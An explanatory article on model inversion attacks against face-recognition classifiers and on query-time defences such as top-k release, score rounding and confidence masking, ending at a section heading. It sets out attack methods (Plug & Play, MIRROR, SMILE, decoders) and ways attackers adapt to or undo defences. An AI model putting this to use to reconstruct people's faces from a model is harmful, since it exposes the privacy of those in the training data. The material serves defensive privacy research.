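# Defences against model inversion: releasing only the top labels, masking confidence scores and transforming inputs

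## How model inversion works and where a defence can intervene

Model inversion is an attack on the privacy of a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker has some access to the trained model but none to that data, and uses the model to build examples of what it learned to recognise. The standard case is face recognition, where the attacker uses a classifier that names people from photographs to produce a portrait of one of those people. In their survey *Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note that these attacks usually recover representative examples rather than the whole training set. A portrait may show who a person is even if it matches no photograph in that set.

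Some defences act only when someone queries the model. The operator can return less of the model's answer, distort the numbers in it, or make several randomly altered copies of each incoming image and combine the model's answers to them. How well these defences work depends on what an attacker needs from an answer.

### What a classifier returns

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its last layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, giving positive numbers that add up to one.

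For example, a model that classifies photographs of three people, Ada, Ben and Cleo, might compute the logits 4, 2 and 1 for one photograph. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and their sum is 64.7. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.844 for Ada, 0.114 for Ben and 0.042 for Cleo. This list is the score vector, and the predicted label is Ada, the class with the highest score.

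Now suppose that someone retouches the photograph slightly and Ada's logit rises to 4.1. The label is still Ada, but the score rises from 0.844 to 0.857. An attacker who wants a picture of Ada can see from the higher score that the retouching went in the right direction and try more of the same, but an attacker who sees only the label learns nothing from the change. Most inversion attacks consist of repeating this small step many times.

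### What the attacker gains

*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) describes a phone that unlocks by face recognition. A thief who obtains only the recognition model could reconstruct the owner's face and identify them from it. *MIRROR* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022) describes a further security risk: if the model controls access to a building, an intruder could use the reconstructed face as a disguise.

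Membership inference and model extraction also target trained models, but their aims differ from those of inversion. In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and tries to find out whether it was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) studies how to do this by querying the model. The answer can be damaging, for example if everyone in the training set had the same disease, but the attack doesn't produce a new picture of anyone. Model extraction, or model stealing, copies what the model does, often by training a substitute on the original's outputs. It threatens the owner's intellectual property more than the privacy of people in the training data, though a stolen copy can be used for inversion.

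### The face attack of 2015

Model inversion began in 2014, when Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues inferred patients' genetic markers from a model that suggested doses of the drug warfarin. Their method tried every possible value of the marker and kept the most likely one. Trying every possibility is infeasible for a photograph, which has thousands of unknown pixels that can each be any shade of grey.

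Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, replaced the exhaustive search with an optimisation. Their algorithm starts from an image of zeros and tries to reduce a loss, defined as one minus the model's score for the target person. At each step it computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It runs for up to 5,000 steps and stops early if 100 steps bring no improvement.

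The model inversion attack targeted three small networks that recognised 40 people from a face collection made at AT&T's Cambridge laboratory. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared each reconstructed face with five photographs and either picked the matching person or said the person was absent. For the simplest network, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and when the person was among the five, they found the match up to 87% of the time. Guessing would have been right under 20% of the time. Reconstructing a face from this network took 1.4 seconds on average.

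Those runs used gradients that the attackers computed from the model's weights. Without the weights, an attacker can estimate a gradient by changing pixels slightly and observing how the score changes. This takes roughly two queries per pixel, or about 20,000 queries per step on these images. The method worked well on the simplest network, but for the other two, Fredrikson and colleagues estimated 50 to 80 days per experiment. They also tested rounding the scores as a countermeasure and remarked that recovering a face would seem impossible if the service returned only a class label.

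### The modern attack, step by step

The 2015 method fails on modern deep networks. These networks give high scores to many images that look meaningless to people, and an optimiser that can set every pixel finds one of those long before it finds a face. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) addressed this by restricting the search to realistic images. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (the latent code) into an image, on public photographs of faces, which need not include the target's. The attacker then adjusts the latent code instead of the pixels, so every candidate is at least a plausible face. This attack improved identification accuracy by about 75% over earlier work.

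Most later attacks fit one formula, which Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, give in essentially this form:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; L_{id}(T(G(z)), c) + \gamma\, L_{prior}(z)$$

The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$ into an image of a face, $G(z)$, and the target classifier $T$ produces the output $T(G(z))$ for that face. The identity loss $L_{id}$ is small when this output favours the class $c$ that the attacker is after. The prior loss $L_{prior}$ is small when the image looks realistic, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of realism relative to identity. "Arg min" means the value of $z$ that makes the total loss smallest. The attacker feeds that value, $z^*$, into the generator to get the portrait.

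Struppek and colleagues' Plug & Play Attack (PPA) is the version that researchers still use to test defences. Zhang and colleagues use it, as does *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026). Its generator is usually a publicly available StyleGAN2 trained on the Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ) photographs. The attacker can use the same generator, without retraining it, against any face classifier.

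PPA first selects its starting points. The attacker draws 2,000 random latent codes, generates a face from each, and runs every face and its mirror image through the target classifier. For each target person, the attacker keeps the 200 codes with the highest average score for the next stage.

The attack then optimises the latent code. At each step it generates an image from the code, crops it at random, passes the crop through the classifier and computes the loss. It backpropagates the loss through the classifier and the generator and adjusts the code slightly. In StyleGAN2 this is an intermediate code, in which separate facial features are easier to change independently. The random crops stop the attack from settling on an image that fools the classifier only in one exact framing, and they also make PPA somewhat more robust to defences that randomise the input.

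The choice of loss matters more than one might expect. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the target's logit equals the target's score minus one. For Ada's photograph that is 0.844 − 1, or −0.156. Once the score reaches 0.999 it is −0.001 and the search has practically stopped, even if the face on the screen still resembles the random stranger it started from. Struppek and colleagues therefore measure the identity loss as a distance in hyperbolic geometry, the Poincaré distance:

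$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

The vector $u$ holds the logits, divided by the sum of their absolute values. The vector $v$ has 0.9999 at the target class's position and zeros elsewhere. As the length of $u$ approaches one, the denominator approaches zero and the distance grows steeply, which keeps the gradients usable at high scores. In a test on one FaceScrub classifier, replacing this distance with cross-entropy cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 76%.

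By the end of the optimisation, nearly all 200 candidates score close to 1.0, including some that look nothing like the target. PPA separates them on the assumption that cropping lowers the score of an accidental match but not that of a true likeness. The attacker makes 100 random crops of each candidate, averages the target's score over them and keeps the 50 candidates with the highest averages. Without this selection, the success rate in the same test fell to 80%.

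PPA leaves out the prior loss. In earlier attacks, this loss came from the discriminator, the network trained alongside the generator to distinguish real public photographs from generated ones. The prior loss pulls the portrait towards the public photographs and so away from the private ones. When Struppek and colleagues added it back, the success rate dropped to 79%. The complete attack takes about five minutes on one graphics processor to produce 200 candidates.

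An older approach uses a trained decoder network instead of a search. The attacker sends public images to the model, collects the score vectors and trains the decoder to turn them back into images. Given the score vector of a private photograph, the decoder then estimates the photograph in one pass. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that these early decoders did well only on shallow models and greyscale images. They still matter for defences because several methods of altering scores were developed against such decoders.

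### How much the attacker can see

PPA as published requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. A company that offers its classifier over the internet normally grants only black-box access, which lets clients send images and read the answers. Those answers can vary in detail, as the example of Ada's photograph shows.

| Access | What the attacker sees | What the attack can use |
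|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, logits (4, 2, 1) and scores | Exact gradients for every step |
| Full scores | Ada 0.844, Ben 0.114, Cleo 0.042 | A ranking of candidates; gradients estimated from many queries |
| Top-k with scores (k = 2) | Ada 0.844, Ben 0.114 | The same, while the target is among the top two |
| Top-k without scores (k = 2) | Ada, Ben | The target's rank, if it is among the top two |
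| Label-only | Ada | Whether the candidate counts as the target |

An attacker who can see a model's full scores but not its weights needs more queries and has a less convenient attack, but may still succeed. An and colleagues replaced gradients with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of latent codes, recombines and mutates those whose faces score highest for the target, and repeats. They tested it against two commercial services, Microsoft's Azure face recognition and Clarifai. The service under attack gave every reconstruction the target's label, and a different model gave more than half of them the same label. The second result is stronger evidence that the attack worked, because an image that only exploits one model's flaws would seldom get the same label from another.

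Top-k release hinders the attacker most at the start of the search. If a model has a thousand classes, it will rarely rank the target among its top five for a random face, and until it does, the attacker cannot tell a promising candidate from a useless one. Under label-only access, the attacker still has this problem after finding a face with the right label, because further improvements to the face do not change the output.

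### Where the three defences act

Top-k release and confidence masking both act after the softmax. Top-k release removes entries from the score vector, and in its strictest form returns only the top label. Confidence masking keeps the entries but changes their values, always or nearly always preserving the predicted label. An input-transformation ensemble acts on both the input and the output. It makes several randomly altered copies of the image, runs the classifier on each, and returns the average scores or the majority label.

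All three defences can hurt an attack like PPA at every stage. Zhang and colleagues point out that the target model's outputs guide the whole attack, which uses scores in both rounds of selection and normalised logits in the optimisation. An attacker with worse outputs starts from worse faces, improves them less reliably and has more trouble telling good results from bad.

None of the three defences changes the stored weights. They are a layer of software around a finished model, so an operator can add them to a running service without retraining, but they remove nothing that the model has learned about Ada. Fang and colleagues limit output processing to black-box settings because an attacker who holds the weights can read the output before it is processed. Such an attacker can also run the classifier without the random transformations. These defences would therefore not protect the owner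 of the stolen phone, who needs defences that change the training itself so that less can be recovered from the weights.

### How researchers measure success

The main measure is attack accuracy, which is how many reconstructions a second classifier assigns to the intended person. Researchers train this classifier, usually an Inception-v3, on the same private data as the target model. They do not use the target model itself because the attack has already driven its scores close to 1.0 for good and bad portraits alike. Zhou and colleagues warn that the second classifier's false positives can overstate how much an attack recovered.

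Feature distance compares the images more directly. A network reduces each picture to a list of features, and the smaller the distance between two lists, the more alike the pictures are. Struppek and colleagues measure the distance from each reconstruction to the nearest training photograph of the same person. For one FaceScrub model, they obtained a distance of 0.72 using FaceNet, an independent face-recognition network, against a baseline of 0.63 computed on the dataset itself. Fang and colleagues instead measure the distance to the average of the person's photographs, so values from different papers are seldom comparable.

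Test accuracy, the share of new photographs that the model labels correctly, measures how useful the model remains to legitimate users under a defence. A defence should be judged on both accuracy and resistance to inversion, because a service that answered at random would resist inversion very well but be useless.

Most of the private data in these experiments comes from two sets of celebrity photographs: FaceScrub, which covers 530 actors and actresses, and CelebA, from which researchers commonly take the 1,000 people with the most pictures. Zhang and colleagues report that an undefended ResNet-152, a common deep image classifier, had a test accuracy of 96.4% on FaceScrub. The PPA attack had an accuracy of 85.9% against it, where random guessing would score about 0.2%. On CelebA, test accuracy was 91.8% and attack accuracy was 73.3%.

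Attack accuracy also depends on the attacker's generator. When Struppek and colleagues replaced the generator trained on Flickr faces with one trained on MetFaces, a set of faces taken from works of art, PPA's accuracy against one undefended CelebA model fell from 83% to 37%. Low accuracy is therefore evidence that a defence works only when compared with the result of the same attack, using the same generator, on the undefended model.

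## The case for releasing less: top-k labels and rounded scores

Most clients of a classifier want to know which class an input belongs to, and the top label is enough for that. The rest of the score vector is of little use to them but can guide an attacker's search, so withholding it makes inversion harder.

### How much one answer can carry

An answer that can take *N* different values carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information. For a label from 1,000 classes, that is about 10 bits. An ordered top five has 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 possible values, so it can carry about 50 bits. A full vector of 1,000 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, can carry up to 32,000 bits.

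| Answer from a 1,000-class model | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One label | 10 bits |
| Ordered top five, labels only | 50 bits |
| Ordered top five with 32-bit scores | 210 bits |
| Full vector of 32-bit scores | 32,000 bits |

These figures are upper limits. A full vector gives far less information than its limit because the scores add up to one and most are close to zero. A label usually gives less than its limit too. Suppose an attacker has a face that the model labels as Ada and tries a slight variation of it. The attacker learns only whether the label is still Ada, which is at most one bit. If the label stays the same 99 times in 100, each answer gives about 0.08 bits on average.

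The ceilings apply to a single query, but an attacker can send many. About 3,200 labels can carry as much information as one full vector, and some black-box attacks send more than 100,000 queries. A low ceiling limits what the attacker can learn from each query but doesn't make inversion impossible. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports recognisable faces from labels alone.

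### What the numbers are worth to an attacker

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the attack's success depends heavily on the gradations in the scores. They took a defended model that gave very high scores even to unfamiliar faces and softened those scores with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number *T* before the softmax. Dividing Ada's logits by 2, for example, lowers her score from 0.844 to 0.629 and raises Ben's from 0.114 to 0.231, but the order of the classes never changes. As the researchers raised *T* from 4 to 35, the model's average confidence on unfamiliar faces fell from 0.90 to 0.37 and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%, while test accuracy stayed at around 94%.

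A client who saw only labels would have received the same answers at every temperature, so the attack gained 55 percentage points from changes that such a client could not have noticed. This did not test top-k release, because the attack, PPA, also used the model's weights.

In an earlier case, from 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked decision trees on BigML, a marketplace for models. A decision tree classifies a record by applying a series of tests to it. Anyone who downloaded one of these trees could also see how many training records had followed each path through it. The attackers knew most of a survey respondent's answers and tried to infer whether the person had also reported watching an X-rated film in the past year. When they could only query the tree, 39% of their "yes" guesses were right. When they also had the tree's structure and the counts, all of their "yes" guesses were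 right, although the attack found fewer than 1% of the people who had said yes. Fredrikson and colleagues credit the improvement to the counts.

### Rounding the scores

An operator can also round every score to fewer decimal places. As *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes, inversion depends on outputs that shift with small changes in the input, and rounding hides the small shifts.

The black-box attack of 2015 is especially vulnerable to this because it estimates its gradient from pairs of nearly identical images. For each pixel $i$, it computes

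$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{s(x + h e_i) - s(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $s$ is the target's score, $x$ is the current image, $e_i$ stands for a change to pixel $i$ alone, and $h$ is the size of that change. One pixel out of about 10,000 has little effect on a face, so the two scores might be 0.4315 and 0.4312. The difference tells the attacker to brighten the pixel. If the service rounds to the nearest 0.01, it returns 0.43 both times and the estimated slope is zero.

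Occasionally the two scores lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, 0.4351 and 0.4348 become 0.44 and 0.43, which makes the slope look about 33 times as steep as it is. The attacker's estimated gradient is therefore mostly zeros, with a few greatly exaggerated values.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding on the simplest of their face-recognition networks, which was trained to recognise 40 people. They ran the attack with raw 64-bit scores and with scores rounded to the nearest 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The attack no longer produced a recognisable face at 0.05, and it produced no image at 0.1. This is likely because a network that cannot identify the person in a picture gives each of the 40 people a score of about 0.025, which is zero when rounded to the nearest 0.1. The attack starts from a blank image, which stays blank if changing any single pixel still gives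 a score of zero.

Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that a service could return scores that were useful for many purposes and still resist reconstruction, but their test was too narrow to establish this. They showed reconstructed images, gave no accuracy figures, and said they had not yet evaluated attacks adapted to the rounding.

An attacker can adapt to rounding by making bigger changes. An attack that alters a latent code changes the whole face at once and may move the target's score from 0.43 to 0.61, a difference that is still visible after rounding to the nearest 0.1. Rounding would hinder such an attack mainly at the start, when every candidate's score rounds to zero, and near the end, when the scores for a fair likeness and an excellent one both round to 1.0.

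### Waiting for the target to appear

If a 1,000-class model returns scores for only its top five labels, the attacker can't see Ada's score until she is one of the five. Until then, the attacker can't tell that a face scoring 0.0009 for her is better than one scoring 0.0002.

If all classes were equally likely to appear in the top five, the target would appear there for one random face in 200 on average. An attacker who tried 600 faces would have a 95% chance of seeing the target at least once. Of the 2,000 random faces that PPA starts from, only about 10 would get any score for the target.

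This makes the attacker search longer but doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can keep generating faces until the target appears in an answer. The score then stays visible as long as the search stays close enough to the target. The attacker can also reuse the same random faces for every target, since each answer names five people. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of a commercial face-recognition query at $0.001 or more, so 600 tries would cost at least 60 cents.

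But equal likelihood is a generous assumption. Li and colleagues ran 20,000 generated faces through a model that recognised 8,631 people and counted how often each person was the top label. If everyone had been equally likely, about 10% of those people would never have been the top label, but 65.9% never were, and only 9% were five times or more. Doubling the number of faces barely helped, because most of the new ones were labelled as people who already had many. A generator trained on the more varied Flickr photographs produced faces matching more people, but the distribution was still very uneven.

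These counts are for the top label, so releasing the top five would reveal more people. Even so, it could take many more than 200 tries to reveal someone who looks unlike the faces the generator usually produces. Top-k release protects such a person better than the simple calculation suggests, and someone with a more typical face less well.

Li and colleagues' attack, SMILE, handles the rare classes by training a local copy of the model on the model's outputs. A full score vector includes a small score even for a person who never ranks first, which the copy can learn from. Top-k release would remove most of these small scores.

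### Inverting a truncated vector

Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, tested whether an attacker can use a decoder, or inversion network, to reconstruct inputs from a shortened score vector. Earlier decoders, trained on full vectors, produced meaningless images when only a few scores were available.

Yang and colleagues solved this by shortening the training vectors too. For each public image, they kept the *m* highest scores, set the rest to zero, and trained the decoder to recover the image from the remaining scores. With *m* = 2, Ada's vector of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 would become 0.844, 0.114 and 0.

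The main target was a classifier that recognised the 530 people in FaceScrub from small greyscale pictures with 85.7% accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained the decoder on 195,727 CelebA pictures after removing the 296 celebrities who also appear in FaceScrub, so the training data included none of the people whose faces the decoder would later reconstruct.

| Scores kept | What the decoder recovered |
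|---|---|
| 530 (all) | A recognisable face |
| 100 | A recognisable face; one photographed from the side still appears from the side |
| 50 | A recognisable but more generic face; the side view becomes a front view |
| 10 | Much the same as with 50 |
| 1 | A recognisable front view of each person, in a separate test |

They also attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, keeping 3, 5 or all 10 scores, and again got recognisable images at every level. Reducing the number of people the face classifier could identify had a similar effect to truncation, making the reconstructions more generic even with all the scores.

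The first four rows of the table cover attempts to reconstruct the particular photograph that produced the scores, while the test with one score was an attempt to reconstruct the private classes themselves. Yang and colleagues trained a decoder on vectors that kept only the top class's score and set the rest to zero. After training, they gave it a vector with a one for the chosen person and zeros for everyone else, and it produced a portrait with that person's general features, such as the eyes, nose and beard.

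Truncation removed the details of a photograph, such as the angle of the head, before it removed the person's identity. This helps a client who wants to keep an uploaded picture private, but it helps the people in the training data much less.

The faces in these tests were small, and Yang and colleagues judged the results by eye. The attack did badly in later comparisons. An and colleagues found that it produced blurry, average-looking faces on larger colour models, and Jeong, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Model Inversion*, measured its accuracy at only 4.4% on a face-recognition task. The 2019 experiment shows that an attacker can adapt a decoder to truncated answers, but it is weak evidence of how much truncation would hinder a stronger attack.

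### Searching with a single score

MIRROR, An and colleagues' genetic search, needs only the target's score from each answer. The best latent code passes unchanged into the next generation. The rest of that generation comes from parents chosen according to their scores, which also determine how much each parent contributes. If the parents' scores are 0.3 and 0.1, the child takes each of its numbers from the first parent with a probability of 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. After mutation, the algorithm pulls extreme values back into the range that gives realistic faces. It stops early if the best score passes a set threshold.

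Withholding the other 999 scores would not hinder this attack if the service still returned the target's score. Under top-*k* release, the service returns that score only when the target is in the top *k*. Otherwise, the algorithm has no score to select by, and the mixing rule gives zero divided by zero when neither parent has a visible score. But Li and colleagues count 100,000 random faces in MIRROR's first stage. If one in 200 had the target in its top five, the attacker would start with about 500 usable codes.

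For the tests on Azure and Clarifai, An and colleagues uploaded pictures of eight people from VGGFace2, a public set of face photographs, and then attacked through the services' ordinary interfaces. The detailed results show how much harder it was to convince a model that had played no part in the search:

| Service | Accepted by the service | Ranked first by another model | In another model's top five |
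|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 100% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Clarifai | 100% | 37.5% | 87.5% |

An and colleagues' figure of "50%+" for recognition by another model therefore fits the top-five results. The rate was three in eight by the stricter standard.

These tests are good evidence that an attacker who sees the scores can invert a real service without its weights. They are much weaker evidence about top-k release. With eight classes, a top-five answer leaves out only three, so the target's score would be visible for most random faces. A service that recognises thousands of people would leave out the target's score most of the time.

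Even with the scores, the search is much weaker than an attack that uses the weights. On Jeong and colleagues' face-recognition task, MIRROR's accuracy was 81% with the weights and 20% without them. By Li and colleagues' count, the search also takes 120,000 queries for the first person and 20,000 for each person after that. At $0.001 a query, the first face would cost $120. Jeong and colleagues report that Clarifai limited clients to 5,000 queries a day, so the attack on the first person would take 24 days.

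An operator shouldn't count on attacks continuing to need so many queries. SMILE needs about 3,500 for the first person, which is less than one day's allowance at Clarifai. The number of queries an attack needs fell by a factor of 34 between 2022 and 2025. However, SMILE achieved this with full outputs, and top-k release would remove much of the information its local copy learns from.

### Newer evidence on top-k release

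Commercial services were already limiting how many labels they returned in 2019. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Clarifai returned its top 10 classes, and Google Cloud Vision returned up to 20 out of more than 10,000. Attack research has often assumed access to more of the model's output. *PPO-MI* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that adjusts the latent code step by step to make the model's probability for the target as high as possible. This requires access to the model's probabilities, but not its weights.

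Model extraction provides more direct measurements. In one test in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, the original model classified 94.6% of images correctly across ten classes. A copy trained on its full score vectors reached 71.1%, and a copy trained on its labels reached 53.6%. *Caliber* (2026) attributes the advantage of full vectors to what they reveal about similarities between classes. Ada's photograph, for instance, scores 0.114 for Ben and 0.042 for Cleo, which suggests that Ada looks more like Ben, something the label alone would not show.

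Better copies also help with inversion, because the attacker has the copy's weights and can run a white-box attack on it. SMILE finds its starting points this way. Withholding scores should make these attacks less effective or make them take more effort, at least when the client can't recover the missing values. Recovering them may be possible with some language models.

It is hard to say how much less effective an attack becomes when a model releases less. The most useful experiment would run one modern attack against the same large face classifier at *k* = 1, 5, 10 and 100, with and without scores, and report attack accuracy and the number of queries for each setting. Yang and colleagues' 2019 test comes closest of the work described here, but it used a much weaker attack.

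### What clients lose

Some clients need calibrated scores as well as the right label. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that, for example, about 90% of the predictions with a score of 0.9 are correct. Clients can use these scores to decide which predictions to trust and which to send to a person for review.

Suppose an airport gate should open automatically only when the score is at least 0.99. Rounding to the nearest 0.05, the level at which Fredrikson and colleagues stopped getting recognisable faces, turns both 0.976 and 0.999 into 1.0. If the scores are calibrated, the first prediction is 24 times as likely to be wrong as the second. The same rounding turns a 2% chance of a serious disease into zero. A client who receives only labels can't tell a near tie, such as 0.45 against 0.44, from a clear result like Ada's 0.844 against 0.114.

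The operator can avoid some of this loss by comparing the exact score with a threshold inside the service and returning only "accept" or "refer to a person". This works for the airport, which has one fixed threshold, but not for a clinic that wants to combine the probability with a blood test result, or a bank that adjusts its threshold as the cost of fraud changes.

Fredrikson and colleagues wrote that an operator could avoid attacks like theirs with "negligible degradation to utility". That claim is reasonable for a client who only wants a name, but not for the clinic or the bank. A careful client also wants scores that drop when a face is unfamiliar, but when Zhang and colleagues made the scores drop in this way, attack accuracy nearly tripled.

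## The case for altering scores while keeping the label

Confidence masking lets clients such as the clinic still receive a full score vector. The service changes the values but not the top class, and it doesn't have to retrain the model.

Suppose the service changes Ada's scores from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.840, 0.060 and 0.100. A client still gets the right name with almost the same confidence. But Cleo's score is now higher than Ben's, so an attacker who uses the small scores to rebuild Ada's face would wrongly infer that she looks more like Cleo than like Ben.

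### Choosing what to release

Let $f(x)$ be the true score vector for an image $x$, and $p$ the vector that the service releases. Confidence masking is then an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{p}\ \text{leak}(x,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert p-f(x)\rVert\le\varepsilon,\quad \arg\max_i p_i=\arg\max_i f_i(x),\quad p_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i p_i=1$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far the scores may move. The other conditions keep the top class unchanged and ensure that the released scores are still probabilities. The methods differ mainly in how they measure the leak, which depends on the attacker the designer assumes.

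Masking the scores can defeat an attacker who uses a decoder but barely slow one who searches query by query. The decoder relies on the whole vector, so small errors in it can spoil the picture. The searching attacker only needs to know whether one candidate is better than the last, and, as with rounding, small errors seldom hide this if the whole face changes between queries.

Most of the tests below use the kind of decoder that Yang, Chang and Liang introduced in 2019. The decoder usually tries to reconstruct the photograph that produced one particular answer from the model. The tests measure the mean squared error between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction, and a larger error means a better defence.

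### Random noise

The simplest mask adds a random number to each score. Alves and Kundu proposed this in 2020, in *Towards Adversarial Attack Resistant Deep Neural Networks*, to defend against attackers who search through repeated queries, estimating gradients by comparing the scores of two nearly identical images. Like rounding, the noise hides the difference between those scores. It comes from a long-tailed distribution, so most of the values are small and the label seldom changes.

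An attacker could send the same image many times and average the answers. To prevent this, Alves and Kundu use the image as the seed for the random numbers, so that a repeated image always gets the same noise. When they only hashed the image to make the seed, nearly identical images often got the same seed, and an attacker could cancel the noise by subtracting one score from the other. Encrypting the image before hashing it solved this, although an attacker can still average over slightly different images.

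The evidence for this defence is thin. Alves and Kundu tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, by altering pictures until the classifier mislabelled them. Without the defence, the classifier labelled a deer as a truck with 99% confidence after three steps, but the attack did not converge when the defence was used. They showed single examples, gave no success rates and did not try to reconstruct training data.

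### Noise with a privacy guarantee

*One Parameter Defense* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses noise with a provable property. It assumes an attacker who trains a decoder. The method's only setting is the privacy budget $\varepsilon$, which here controls the randomness, not the permitted distortion.

The method sorts the scores and gives each one its own range, with boundaries halfway between neighbouring scores. For Ada's photograph, the ranges are 0 to 0.078 for Cleo, 0.078 to 0.479 for Ben and 0.479 to 1 for Ada. The method then picks one of five evenly spaced values from each range at random, favouring those close to the true score. Because the ranges don't overlap, the order of the classes can't change.

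Suppose it picks 0.047, 0.078 and 0.792. These don't add up to one, so the method converts them with a formula much like the softmax:

$$z_i=\frac{\exp(\varepsilon y'_i/2)}{\sum_j \exp(\varepsilon y'_j/2)}$$

where $y'_i$ is the value picked for class $i$. With $\varepsilon=2$, the service releases 0.509 for Ada, 0.249 for Ben and 0.242 for Cleo. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it releases 0.341, 0.330 and 0.329. Ada still comes first, but the clinic could do nothing with these numbers.

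The guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much the probability of any released result can change when the hidden data change slightly. The limit is a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ for each score and $e^{k\varepsilon}$ for a vector of $k$ scores. Ye and colleagues apply the guarantee to the score vector, not the training data, and it weakens each time a client sends the same image. By their formula, a ten-class model with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a total privacy budget of 2 could answer seven queries about one image. For a model with 1,000 classes, the same $\varepsilon$ gives a factor of $e^{100}$, which is too large to provide any protection.

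The proof also covers very few cases, because it applies only to two score vectors in which each pair of neighbouring sorted scores has the same sum in both. If the number of classes is odd, no two different vectors meet this condition. If it is even, two vectors meet it only when their sorted scores differ by the same amount, alternately up and down.

In the experiments, classification accuracy did not change. Decoder error rose from 0.392 to 0.426 on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=0.1$, but fell slightly on two greyscale datasets, from 0.935 to 0.924 on MNIST's handwritten digits and from 0.708 to 0.691 on Fashion-MNIST's clothes. Ye and colleagues argue that pixel error is a poor guide to whether a person can recognise a picture, and their reconstructions do look vaguer with the defence.

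They also tried training the decoder on the defended vectors, as an attacker who knew of the defence would, and report that the training "did not converge". This is weak evidence of safety, because a decoder that fails on nearly flat vectors may still work if the attacker first undoes the final conversion. An attacker who knows $\varepsilon$ can easily do this by taking the logarithm of the ratio of two released scores and multiplying it by $2/\varepsilon$, which gives the difference between the values the method picked. For Ada and Cleo, the result is 0.745, close to the true difference of 0.802.

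### Purifying the scores with an autoencoder

Noise adds errors to the vector, whereas PURIFIER is meant to remove the detail that distinguishes one photograph's vector from another's. Yang, Wang and colleagues presented it in *Purifier* (2023), mainly as a defence against membership inference. Classifiers tend to be more confident about their training photographs than about new ones, and PURIFIER makes the vectors for both look alike.

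The main part of one such defence is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and then rebuilds it. The defender trains the autoencoder on the classifier's score vectors for photographs outside the classifier's training set. The autoencoder also receives the predicted label and adds Gaussian noise to the code. It therefore learns to produce a typical score vector for an unfamiliar photograph with that label. When the classifier gives an unusually confident vector for a photograph it was trained on, the autoencoder makes that vector resemble those for unfamiliar photographs.

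The other part, the label swapper, deliberately gives wrong answers. A model that labels all its training photographs correctly but only 78% of new ones gives membership away through the labels alone. The swapper closes this gap by choosing a fixed share of the training photographs and changing their labels:

$$\text{swap rate}=\frac{\text{training accuracy}-\text{test accuracy}}{\text{training accuracy}}$$

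On FaceScrub, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy 77.68%, so the swapper mislabels about 22% of the training photographs. It identifies these photographs by comparing each incoming score vector with the stored vectors of the ones selected for mislabelling. The 2023 version swaps the top class with the runner-up. *Defending Data Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models by Mitigating Prediction Distinguishability* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the extended version, which swaps the top class with a randomly chosen one before the autoencoder runs.

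The swapper should have little effect on inversion because it acts only when two vectors are almost identical (within 0.0000001 on FaceScrub in the extended version). A generated face's vector will hardly ever be that close to a stored photograph's, so the attacker will normally get the true label.

Against a decoder, PURIFIER raised the error on FaceScrub from 0.0114 to 0.0454. Microsoft's face-recognition service rated the similarity between the original and reconstructed faces at 0.24 without the defence and 0.14 with it. Test accuracy fell by only 0.16 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also tested simpler options on the same classifier:

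| What the service releases | Decoder error on FaceScrub |
|---|---|
| True scores | 0.0114 |
| Scores with random noise | 0.0175 |
| Only the label, as a one and 529 zeros | 0.0420 |
| PURIFIER's scores | 0.0454 |

The decoder did about as badly with PURIFIER's scores as with the label alone. That is a good result for privacy, given that the client still gets a full vector. But it also suggests that the purified scores contain little about the particular photograph beyond its label, so they may be of little use to a client who wants to know how unusual the photograph is.

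Yang and colleagues trained a decoder for each defended classifier, so it could adapt to the purified scores. However, the test they call adaptive covers only membership inference. They also exclude attacks that learn about a class by watching how the answers change from one image to another, citing MIRROR, the genetic search described above, as an example. The extended version is also slow. On a set of shopping records, a defended query took 67 times as long as an undefended one because the swapper compared it with every training record.

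### Noise that misleads the decoder

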